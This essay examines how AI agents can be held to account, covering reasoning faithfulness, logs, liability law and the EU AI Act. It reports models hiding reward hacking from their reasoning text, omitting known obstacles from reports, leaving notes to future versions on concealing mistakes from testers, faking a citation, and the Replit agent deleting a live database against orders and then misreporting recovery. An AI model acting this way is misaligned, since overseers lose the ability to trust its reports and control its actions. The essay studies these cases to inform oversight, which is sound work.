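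Those models are now old, and the figures vary widely with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the study used only one kind of hint. A planted hint is also unusual in a question, so a model's failure to mention it may be a poor guide to how faithfully the model explains ordinary work. But *Lie to Me* cites research that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings.

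Asking a system directly what influenced it may not help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, though their answers demonstrably used it. A manager who asked the retailer's agent whether the courier's wording had influenced it could get an equally confident denial.

### When the reasoning text does some work

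Another kind of experiment changes the reasoning text to see whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard tests, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer, inserts a mistake, paraphrases the text or replaces it with meaningless filler. A model that gives the same answer with filler did not need the reasoning. It was probably not following what it had written if the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted.

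Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. The reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful on most of the tasks. A likely reason is that a more capable model can work out more of the answer without writing anything down. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports the opposite trend, apparently in error.

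More recent work has found similar results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes whether the continuation follows them. The model sometimes bypasses the error, and how much the text matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites another 2026 study, in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues, who conducted that study, call such reasoning "performative".

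The reasoning text is therefore less trustworthy in the email case. Deciding to paste a health note into a reply takes no long calculation, so the model could have done it without the text. The text is most trustworthy on hard problems with many steps, but many of the actions people want explained are easy ones that the agent should not have taken.

### Comparing the description with the computation

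Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, allows a model's explanation to be compared more directly with what it did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that determined its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

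The model's answer was right and its explanation described a correct way to add, but the model had not added that way. It had presumably learned the explanation from human descriptions of arithmetic, and had separately learned to add. Nobody could have discovered the mismatch by reading the explanation, because it contained no mistake.

In a second example, the model had to calculate five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and the user said they had got 4. The model could not work out the cosine but wrote that it was 0.8. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. With an easier calculation, the square root of 0.64, the written step matched the internal one, but all three explanations read equally well.

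Models seem to have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings. That rate is far too low for an inquiry to rely on such reports.

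Interpretability cannot yet replace the model's account either. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer probably lacks if it rents the model from another company.

### How training changes what a model reports

Training can make a model's reasoning text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Google penalized such shortcuts, but in one small training run, which was not part of any production model, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking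 fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning text. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in that text, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused them to decline.

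An invented example shows what this does to an investigator. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions are shortcuts at the start, and that they become 26 per cent more common, like the features that Google measured. The shortcuts that go unmentioned are then:

start: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11

end: 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

At the start, 911 solutions have reasoning text that mentions no shortcut. Of these, 900 are honest and 11 used a shortcut, so a reader who takes the lack of a mention to mean no shortcut was used is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. At the end there are 920 such solutions, 46 of which used a shortcut, so the reader is wrong 5 per cent of the time, about four times as often. The reader could not detect this change from the text alone. Most shortcuts are still mentioned in the text, so a mention remains good evidence.

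Mowshowitz quotes Google as writing that it avoids training directly against its monitors to keep the reasoning text useful. A company that buys access to a model has to take such assurances on trust. To judge how much it can infer when the agent doesn't mention a rule, the retailer would need to know how the provider had trained the model, which its own log doesn't record.

The reports that agents write about finished work have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presented two models that scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The technical report, quoted in Mowshowitz's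 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls the obstacles "known", so the models had not simply overlooked them. OpenAI had already shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that one reason was the model's failure to disclose accurately what it had done in some tests.

An omission from an agent's report is harder to spot than a false statement, because the reader sees nothing to doubt. A log can make omissions easy to find if the harness records failures. A request for a missing file then leaves an entry, and software can list every failed call that the report leaves out. The retailer's log would not have helped, because it did not include the failed first query to the order database.

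### The Replit database

A well-known case shows how such a comparison works in practice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent and posting about it on X as he went. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote a detailed confession.

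| What the agent wrote | What could test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | The state of the database | True |
| It had been told to make no changes | Lemkin's earlier messages | True |
| Nobody could restore the data | An attempt to restore it | False: the restore worked |
| It had panicked when its queries returned nothing | The query results, for the empty results; nothing, for the panic | The panic is untestable |

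Most of the public information comes from Lemkin's side, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's confession included a frank admission of fault but was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which mattered most at the time. If Lemkin had believed the data were gone, he might never have tried to restore them. An explanation that admits blame is easy to trust, but the admission had no bearing on whether the rest was accurate.

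The agent gave panic as its only reason, and this was the least useful part of its account, because nobody can fix panic in a language model or establish that it occurred. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That fix followed from the fact that the agent had been able to reach the live database.

### Can a model answer for an earlier run?

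Lemkin questioned his agent soon after the deletion. The retailer's managers may ask theirs a week later, when a new instance of the model, with no memory of the email, will answer using the log the harness gives it. If it writes "I included the note because I thought the courier might need it", the sentence reads like testimony, but the instance is working from the log, as an investigator would from a case file. Another model could do the same job. Unless the managers ask for references to particular entries, they cannot tell which parts of the answer come from the log and which the model has inferred.

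People also answer for things they did not do. A new minister answers to parliament for a predecessor's decisions, relying largely on the files. Parliament accepts this because the minister has taken over the office, along with the duty to answer and the risk of losing the job. A fresh instance has taken on no such office, duty or risk. It can help prepare the answer, but the retailer still has to give it.

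How much a new instance can recover depends on what the harness kept. A model's internal state depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on the text it has received and written so far. If the harness stored that text in full and the provider still runs the same version, a new instance given the text will recompute nearly the same internal state. It can then explain the email about as well as the original could have just after sending it, though the addition example suggests that may not be very well. If the log was redacted or the model is a newer one, the new instance won't have even that ability.

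The file may also contain material that the agent wrote for its successors. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes from testers. An instance that relied on such notes would give a misleading account without adding any falsehood of its own. In another incident, an agent had found the right names for a list of large lakes but could not supply the required web citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Anyone who checked the citation would have found a page that matched the agent's answer. Evidence can test an explanation only if the agent did not write it and could not alter it, which is the main reason for having the harness keep the log.

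### Testing an explanation against the record

With such a log, the managers can treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis. If the agent writes that it included the health note because the courier's message asked for "anything that might affect delivery", the managers can first check whether the stored message contains those words. If it does not, the explanation is wrong. If it does, they still do not know whether the phrase mattered, but they can find out by running the hint experiment on their own case.

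To do this, they disconnect the tools so that no email goes out, then give the same version of the model the stored context. They repeat the run perhaps 100 times, because a model's output varies between runs. Then they delete the courier's phrase and run it another 100 times. If the health note appears in 60 of the first set and 5 of the second, the phrase very probably contributed. If it appears in about 60 of both, the agent's explanation is wrong, however sensible it sounded. This test shows the model's general tendency in that situation, but can't prove what happened in the one run at 10:02. That is probably enough for the managers, since they need to fix the tendency.

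The explanation makes this test practical because it suggests what to remove from a context that may run to thousands of words. A false explanation can still be useful. Ruling it out narrows the search, and a reference to a nonexistent shipping policy may lead the managers to an outdated document in the agent's memory. Even a confirmed explanation identifies a cause but does not show that sending the note was acceptable.

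The customer can't do any of this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning text of openly available models diverges from their final answers, but in most services outsiders receive only the final answer. If the retailer forwards the agent's explanation and keeps the log to itself, the customer has to trust the explanation unless the courier agrees to share its copy of the email for comparison.

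## Can anyone be held to account when no record was kept?

Suppose the retailer's harness had kept no log. The only evidence of the agent's run would be the email in the courier's inbox and whatever the staff remembered. On Nian and colleagues' strict view, nobody could then hold the system to account. But courts have long dealt with missing records, and they can impose consequences, and sometimes obtain answers, without them.

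### The argument for the strict view

The argument of Nian and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Holding an agent system to account means determining whether it complied with policy and assigning responsibility for any violation.
2. To do this, an auditor has to reach a verdict with five parts, and a verdict that lacks any of them is incomplete or untrustworthy.
3. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and an agent system is auditable when its record has all five properties to a sufficient degree.
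4. Therefore no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

Anyone who accepts the first premise has already accepted most of the conclusion. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and his definition does not mention records. Nian and colleagues replace this relationship with an auditor's finding, and in their formal statement the auditor must reach that finding from the record alone, so a verdict based on a witness or on the courier's copy of the email would not count as accountability.

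They also define auditability more loosely, as producing enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Under this looser meaning, the conclusion that accountability requires auditability is true almost by definition, so it adds little.

The third premise also has a gap, because people can sometimes hold an unauditable system to account for a particular act. An organisation sets a threshold for each property, and a system that misses any one of them is not auditable. Suppose the retailer requires its log to cover 90 per cent of the agent's actions, but the log covers only 80 per cent. A surviving entry can still prove that the agent made a forbidden query, and the managers can work out who was responsible for it. The claim is more plausible if it means that, without auditability, nobody can count on being able to judge whatever goes wrong next. *Auditable Agents* itself allows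 that accountability need not be lost completely when logs are missing, which fits the strict claim only if accountability comes in degrees.

Other definitions lead to a different conclusion. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares several, including one by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. Under Lindberg's definition, the person who is owed an account may demand an explanation and punish a failure to give one, which is separate from punishing the conduct itself. So if a retailer cannot explain its agent's email because it logged nothing, that person can still hold the retailer to account for failing to explain.

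### Paying without explaining

In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if there is no record of how it escaped and nobody ever finds out. This is called strict liability, and it means victims do not have to show that anyone was careless.

The EU is extending a form of strict liability to AI systems in December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), claimants don't have to show carelessness, but they still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. That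 is more than the tiger's victim has to prove, and a log could provide some of the evidence.

The email case would probably not qualify. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Its preamble rules out privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds in themselves, so the customer would normally have to rely on data protection law. Lemkin's deleted database would not qualify either, because it held professional data and Lemkin got it back. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear financial losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the Directive does not change that.

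A household accident fits the law better. Suppose a family uses an AI agent to run the heating in its flat. One January night, while the family is away, the agent switches the heating off. A pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the downstairs neighbour's ceiling and furniture. The neighbour has no authority over the agent and no contract with its manufacturer, but the Directive gives a claim to any natural person who suffers such damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The neighbour therefore has to show that people can expect such a product not to let pipes freeze, but does not have to explain why the agent switched the heating off.

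The Directive also deals with the problem of many hands while requiring few records from the victim. If the agent's manufacturer and the supplier of a defective component are both liable, the neighbour can claim the full amount from either. The two firms then settle their shares between themselves, so they, rather than the neighbour, need to know which part failed. If the neighbour cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within one month.

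None of this obliges the manufacturer to give a substantive explanation. It can pay for the ceiling, leave the agent unchanged and pay again if the same thing happens next winter. Repeated payments give it a reason to investigate, but the neighbour has no right under the Directive to learn the results. Strict liability therefore provides the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability, but not the explanation.

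### When the other side produces nothing

In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith showed otherwise. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It relies on the idea that a party with helpful evidence would normally produce it.

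A small calculation shows when the inference works. Suppose firms withhold a damaging log 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. If a court starts with even odds that the log is damaging, a refusal to produce it changes the odds as follows:

0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the odds become 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent.

A firm that never keeps logs has nothing to produce whether its agent behaved well or badly:

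1 / 1 = 1, so the odds stay even.

The inference against the goldsmith was strong because everyone knew he had held the stones. It is much weaker against a firm that made no record, unless it had a duty to record or stopped recording because it expected trouble.

The Product Liability Directive has the same weakness. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. According to the preamble, the order can require the defendant to compile new documents from existing evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a manufacturer that never recorded what its heating agents did has no log at its disposal, so the presumption probably does not apply to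 it.

By itself, such a rule would favour manufacturers that keep nothing. The Directive has other presumptions that partly correct this.

| What the court must find | What it then presumes | Use to the neighbour if there is no log |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence it holds | A defect | Probably none |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Considerable, if the law required the product to be able to log |
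| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Considerable, if the malfunction is beyond dispute |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | Considerable, once a defect is established |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Some, if other evidence makes them likely |

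The second row comes closest to a penalty for failing to keep records. The preamble expressly includes products that lack the means to log their operation when EU or national law requires them. But this concerns the product's equipment, so a missing log from one January night may not be enough. If the agent could log and the family had switched logging off, the neighbour would need another way to make the claim.

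The last row matters most for AI. A court can find proof excessively difficult because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and the claimant can establish that difficulty without explaining them. The neighbour still has to show that a defect is likely. Evidence that the same agent had switched off the heating in other flats that week would help.

The manufacturer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It might have to show that the agent kept the heating on, or that someone in the family switched it off by hand, and a log would be the obvious way to do so. The presumptions give manufacturers a reason to keep records that help their case, although a manufacturer that expects its records to be damaging may still prefer not to have any. They also combine the two punishments that Lindberg separates, because when a manufacturer fails to give an account by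 withholding evidence, the penalty is a finding against its product.

### Which claims the Directive reaches

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 law still covers products marketed before 9 December. The Directive originally gave its date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither law, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. Under the preamble, a product counts as newly marketed when it is substantially modified, whether through an update or through an AI system's continued learning. An agent already on sale could therefore come under the new rules later, and establishing when it did so may require a record of its versions.

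Claimants also depend on national legislation, because a directive normally cannot impose duties on a private company until a member state writes it into its own law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) forecast that many states would struggle to meet the deadline. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time.

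National versions will differ somewhat even where states meet the deadline. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the last presumption in the table easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

For other kinds of harm, including the leaked health note, the EU has no general liability law for AI. The proposed AI Liability Directive was formally withdrawn on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, one of those members,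 discussed gaps such as the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several firms contribute to one system.

Italy has acted on its own. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which anyone harmed by an AI system can obtain disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly against the liability insurer. An Italian customer in the email case might therefore be better placed than a German one.

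### Witnesses and other people's records

Without a log, the retailer's customer would still have other evidence to draw on. The courier has the email. The employees on duty can testify that nobody approved it, which even the earlier log could not establish. The database and the email provider may also have their own logs.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The passenger gave a Canadian tribunal a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while the airline gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The screenshot was enough to hold the airline to account, though nobody learned why the chatbot had given that answer.

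This disproves the strict claim if "record" means the system's own record. It does not show that people can do without evidence, because the passenger had chosen to keep a screenshot. Such evidence also tends to exist only where an agent's actions reach someone outside. If the retailer's agent had read the health note and quietly put the customer at the back of a queue, no one else would have had an email to keep, and the customer might never have noticed.

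Third parties may also refuse to hand over evidence they hold. The Directive leaves it to national law whether they must disclose it. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under the German act a court can order suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence. Third parties can decline to reveal trade secrets. If they refuse without such a ground, the court can penalise them, but it does not presume that the defendant's product was defective, because the defendant withheld nothing.

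Even willing witnesses may each hold only part of the evidence. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without handing everything to one of them. The problem is manageable in the email case, because the courier's copy alone proves the disclosure, but it becomes much harder when a dozen agents from different firms have worked on one task.

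### Counting outcomes

When no individual decision left a record, a large number of decisions may still show a pattern. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to choose whom to interview, keeps no log of its reasoning, and invites 180 of 600 men and 90 of 500 women. The rates are:

men: 180 / 600 = 30 per cent

women: 90 / 500 = 18 per cent

ratio: 18 / 30 = 0.6

In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the agent had treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

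The test cannot show whether the agent treated any particular woman unfairly. At the men's rate, 150 women would have received invitations, about 60 more than did. But the agent rejected 410 women. If the two groups were equally qualified, roughly one in seven of those women lost an interview because of the disparity, and the figures do not identify which ones. Kacianka makes a similar distinction between knowing that texting while driving causes accidents and establishing that Alice's texting caused a particular crash, which requires the facts of that crash.

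Statistics can still force an organisation to explain its decisions. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, women at a Danish company earned on average 6.85 per cent less than men, and employees could not tell how the company set individual pay. The European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is totally opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate. An employer that uses an AI hiring agent without keeping logs could likewise have to justify decisions that it cannot reconstruct.

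However, outcome tests need results for many applicants. The employer has these, but each applicant knows only their own. Outsiders can create their own data by sending in matched fictitious applications that differ only in, say, the name. This is slow, and it works only for decisions that an agent makes often, so it would not help with a single email about a delivery.

### Running the agent again

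Software offers an option that a human official does not. The retailer can give its agent the courier's message again and see what happens. In the earlier test of the agent's explanation, the managers had the stored context to work from. Without a log they have to rebuild it, and several things may have changed:

- The provider may have updated the model, or the retailer may have edited its instructions.
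- The customer's record may be different, or the agent may have added to its memory.
- Tools, outside services and add-on skills may have changed. Nian and colleagues cite such changes as causes of failure in working systems, and they are equally good reasons for a rerun to go differently.
- The database may respond in time on this occasion, so the agent never repeats the query.
- The model's output varies between runs even when everything else is the same.

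A rerun that reproduces the leak is informative despite all this, because it shows that the present system can make the same mistake. A rerun that does not reproduce it shows much less. Suppose the agent attaches a health note in 2 per cent of such replies. The chance that 100 reruns produce no leak at all is:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The managers would see no leaks in their results about one time in eight, even though the agent leaks 200 notes in every 10,000 replies.

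Reruns mostly help the owner, who has the agent and the data. An affected party can sometimes test a public chatbot, but the customer cannot run the retailer's agent on the retailer's database. The Product Liability Directive might make reruns more useful in court. Under its preamble, a court can find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same series has proved defective. Copies of one version of a program are more alike than bottles from one factory, so if the neighbour tested a copy of the heating agent and found a fault, a court might find every copy defective. It is uncertain whether courts will treat a software version as a production series, and the neighbour would still have to establish which version was running that night.

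### A signature hidden in the text

Some researchers have tried to put the missing information in the output itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a document that several agents wrote together but that no longer has its logs or the agents' names, perhaps because someone pasted it into an email. Their method, implicit execution tracing, is meant to identify which agent wrote which part.

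A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing among them. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that determines a pattern of small changes to the scores. The preceding words determine how that pattern maps onto the vocabulary. The agent therefore chooses some tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, this did not significantly affect accuracy.

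An auditor with a register of the keys can later measure how well each token fits each agent's pattern. One token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a stretch of text. If x_j(a) is the fit of token j to agent a, the score for a window of w tokens starting at position t is:

f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)] / w

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in which agent has the highest average marks the point where one agent stopped and another began.

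With four to six agents working together in various arrangements, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to the same purpose, assigned between 74.4% and 84.2% correctly. Language models that had to guess from unmarked text which agent wrote each token were right less than a third of the time. Much of the benefit therefore comes from embedding a signal in the text, whichever of these schemes is used.

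A second experiment used different data and a harder task, which was to name the agent responsible for a failure. The method was right in 33 to 54 per cent of cases with the agents' names intact, and in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent when the researchers removed them. Ordinary methods fell to between 0 and 4.2 per cent without the names, though they had little chance of doing better on transcripts that named nobody. An auditor who relied on the recovered names would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four, so the method can suggest where to look but is far too unreliable for assigning blame.

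The signal also has to be in place beforehand. Every agent must apply its key honestly as it writes, and somebody must keep the register. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Implicit execution tracing therefore keeps a record inside the text, so it is not an exception to the strict claim. In the email case, it might show that the correspondence agent wrote the sentence about the customer's health, if a short email contains enough text to measure. It could not show which agent fetched the note or who allowed it to. The customer would also need a copy of the email from the courier and help from whoever held the keys.

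### Who gets consequences, and who gets answers

| Route | Consequences for the actor | Answer about what happened | Who can use it most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, for the kinds of harm it covers | None required | Injured individuals, whether or not the agent acted for them |
| Adverse inference | Yes, if evidence probably exists | A presumption in place of an answer | The party in court without the evidence |
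| Witnesses and others' records | Possible, if a forum acts on them | Yes, often without the reasons | Whoever knows the witness or holds the copy |
| Outcome tests | Possible, for a pattern | About the pattern only | Owners, regulators and organised groups |
| Reruns | None directly | About the system's present tendency | Owners |

Only witnesses and records held by others can show what an agent did on a particular occasion, and these are themselves evidence. So a narrower version of the strict claim still holds: without some trace, nobody can establish what a given agent did at a given time. Strict liability and adverse inference are consistent with this, because they let a court decide who pays without establishing what the agent did.

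That may be enough for a neighbour with a ruined ceiling. It is less satisfactory when an agent has refused someone a loan or a job, because that person may want to know why in order to contest the decision or apply again. Money also does little to stop the same thing happening again unless the person who pays finds out what to change.

Owners and affected parties lose different things when no record exists. The retailer can rerun its agent, count the agent's mistakes and restrict its access to customer records, so it may learn enough to prevent another leak even if it never finds out what happened at 10:02. As a company, it cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive and would have to rely on its contract with the firm that built the agent. The customer may get compensation through data protection law, using the courier's copy of the email. But if the retailer keeps its test results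 to itself, the customer still gets no explanation.

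## What records does the law require AI systems to keep?

A court can infer little from a firm's lack of logs unless the firm had a duty to keep them. The most detailed general duty to keep logs is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law for those who develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with that duty yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026.

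The duty covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second consists of AI systems that are products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The retailer's correspondence agent belongs to neither group, so the Act would not require a log of its email to the courier.

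An agent that screens job applicants comes under Annex III. Suppose a hotel chain buys one from a software firm. The agent reads each CV, looks up the applicant online, scores them out of 100 and rejects anyone below 60. The software firm is the provider, because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The hotel chain is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority.

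### What the system must be able to record

Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives in full, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logging must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and it must capture events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects its compliance, or a change to its purpose);
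- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

These are tasks for the people who make, use or supervise the system. The log's purposes do not include helping an applicant find out why the agent rejected them.

Article 12 does not define "event" either, so the software firm must decide what to record. Suppose the agent finds a blog post in which an applicant describes a long illness, and lowers the applicant's score from 71 to 54. Discrimination is an obvious risk to fundamental rights in hiring, so there is a good argument that the log must show what the agent read before it scored the applicant. But the firm could reply that times, final scores and error messages are enough for monitoring, and Article 12 does not list the fields this log must contain.

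Article 12 also concerns how the provider designs the system, and does not itself require anyone to switch logging on. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must, where relevant, describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If the software firm's instructions tell the hotel chain to leave logging on, the chain breaks the law by switching it off.

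Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a database. Such a system must be able to record at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database that it searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

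The required records include the verifiers' names because the Act generally forbids a deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The names serve the same purpose as the approval field missing from the retailer's log. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

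Even this list leaves out information that an auditor would want. Suppose a station's cameras produce 20 matches in a day and the verifiers reject 15 of them. The log shows that 75 per cent of the matches were wrong, but it need not show how many faces the system scanned. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the system wrongly flagged 15 people in 1,000 or 15 in a million. The log also need not keep the faces that matched nobody, which protects passers-by but prevents an auditor from finding people the system should have recognised.

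### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but each must keep only the logs under its control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that have to keep records of their internal governance must keep the logs with those records.

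For the screening agent, the duties are as follows.

| Party | What it must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm (provider) | The agent's logs, if it controls them | Six months |
| Software firm (provider) | Technical documentation, which shows how the agent meets the Act's requirements | Ten years after the agent reaches the market |
| Hotel chain (deployer) | The agent's logs, if it controls them | Six months |
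| Company that supplies the language model | Any logs that its contract with the software firm covers | None in the Act |

The Act does not define control, but whichever company runs the agent on its servers, the software firm or the hotel chain, probably controls the logs. If each has a copy, each must keep its own.

The case is harder when the agent sends every CV to a language model on a third company's servers. That company may have the only record of which model version produced a score, but it is a supplier, neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening agent. Article 25 requires the software firm and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. A careful firm would use that agreement to get access to the supplier's logs.

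Neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) specifies when the six months begin. If they run from each entry, and the agent rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, both companies might delete the entry recording that rejection as early as 10 July. An investigator in 2035 could then read how the firm had designed the agent but not what the agent had done to that applicant.

Six months is only a minimum, and hiring records should probably be kept longer. Discrimination may become visible only after hundreds of decisions, and an applicant needs time to discover it and bring a claim. But data protection law discourages employers from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The Act leaves the two companies to weigh these concerns, although both may prefer a short period.

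### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether AI systems on the market comply with the Act. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
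- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Unlawful discrimination by the screening agent would probably count as a breach of this kind. If the hotel chain identified such an incident, it would have to inform the software firm immediately, and then the authority. The firm would have to report the incident as soon as it had established that the agent had caused it, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after either company became aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

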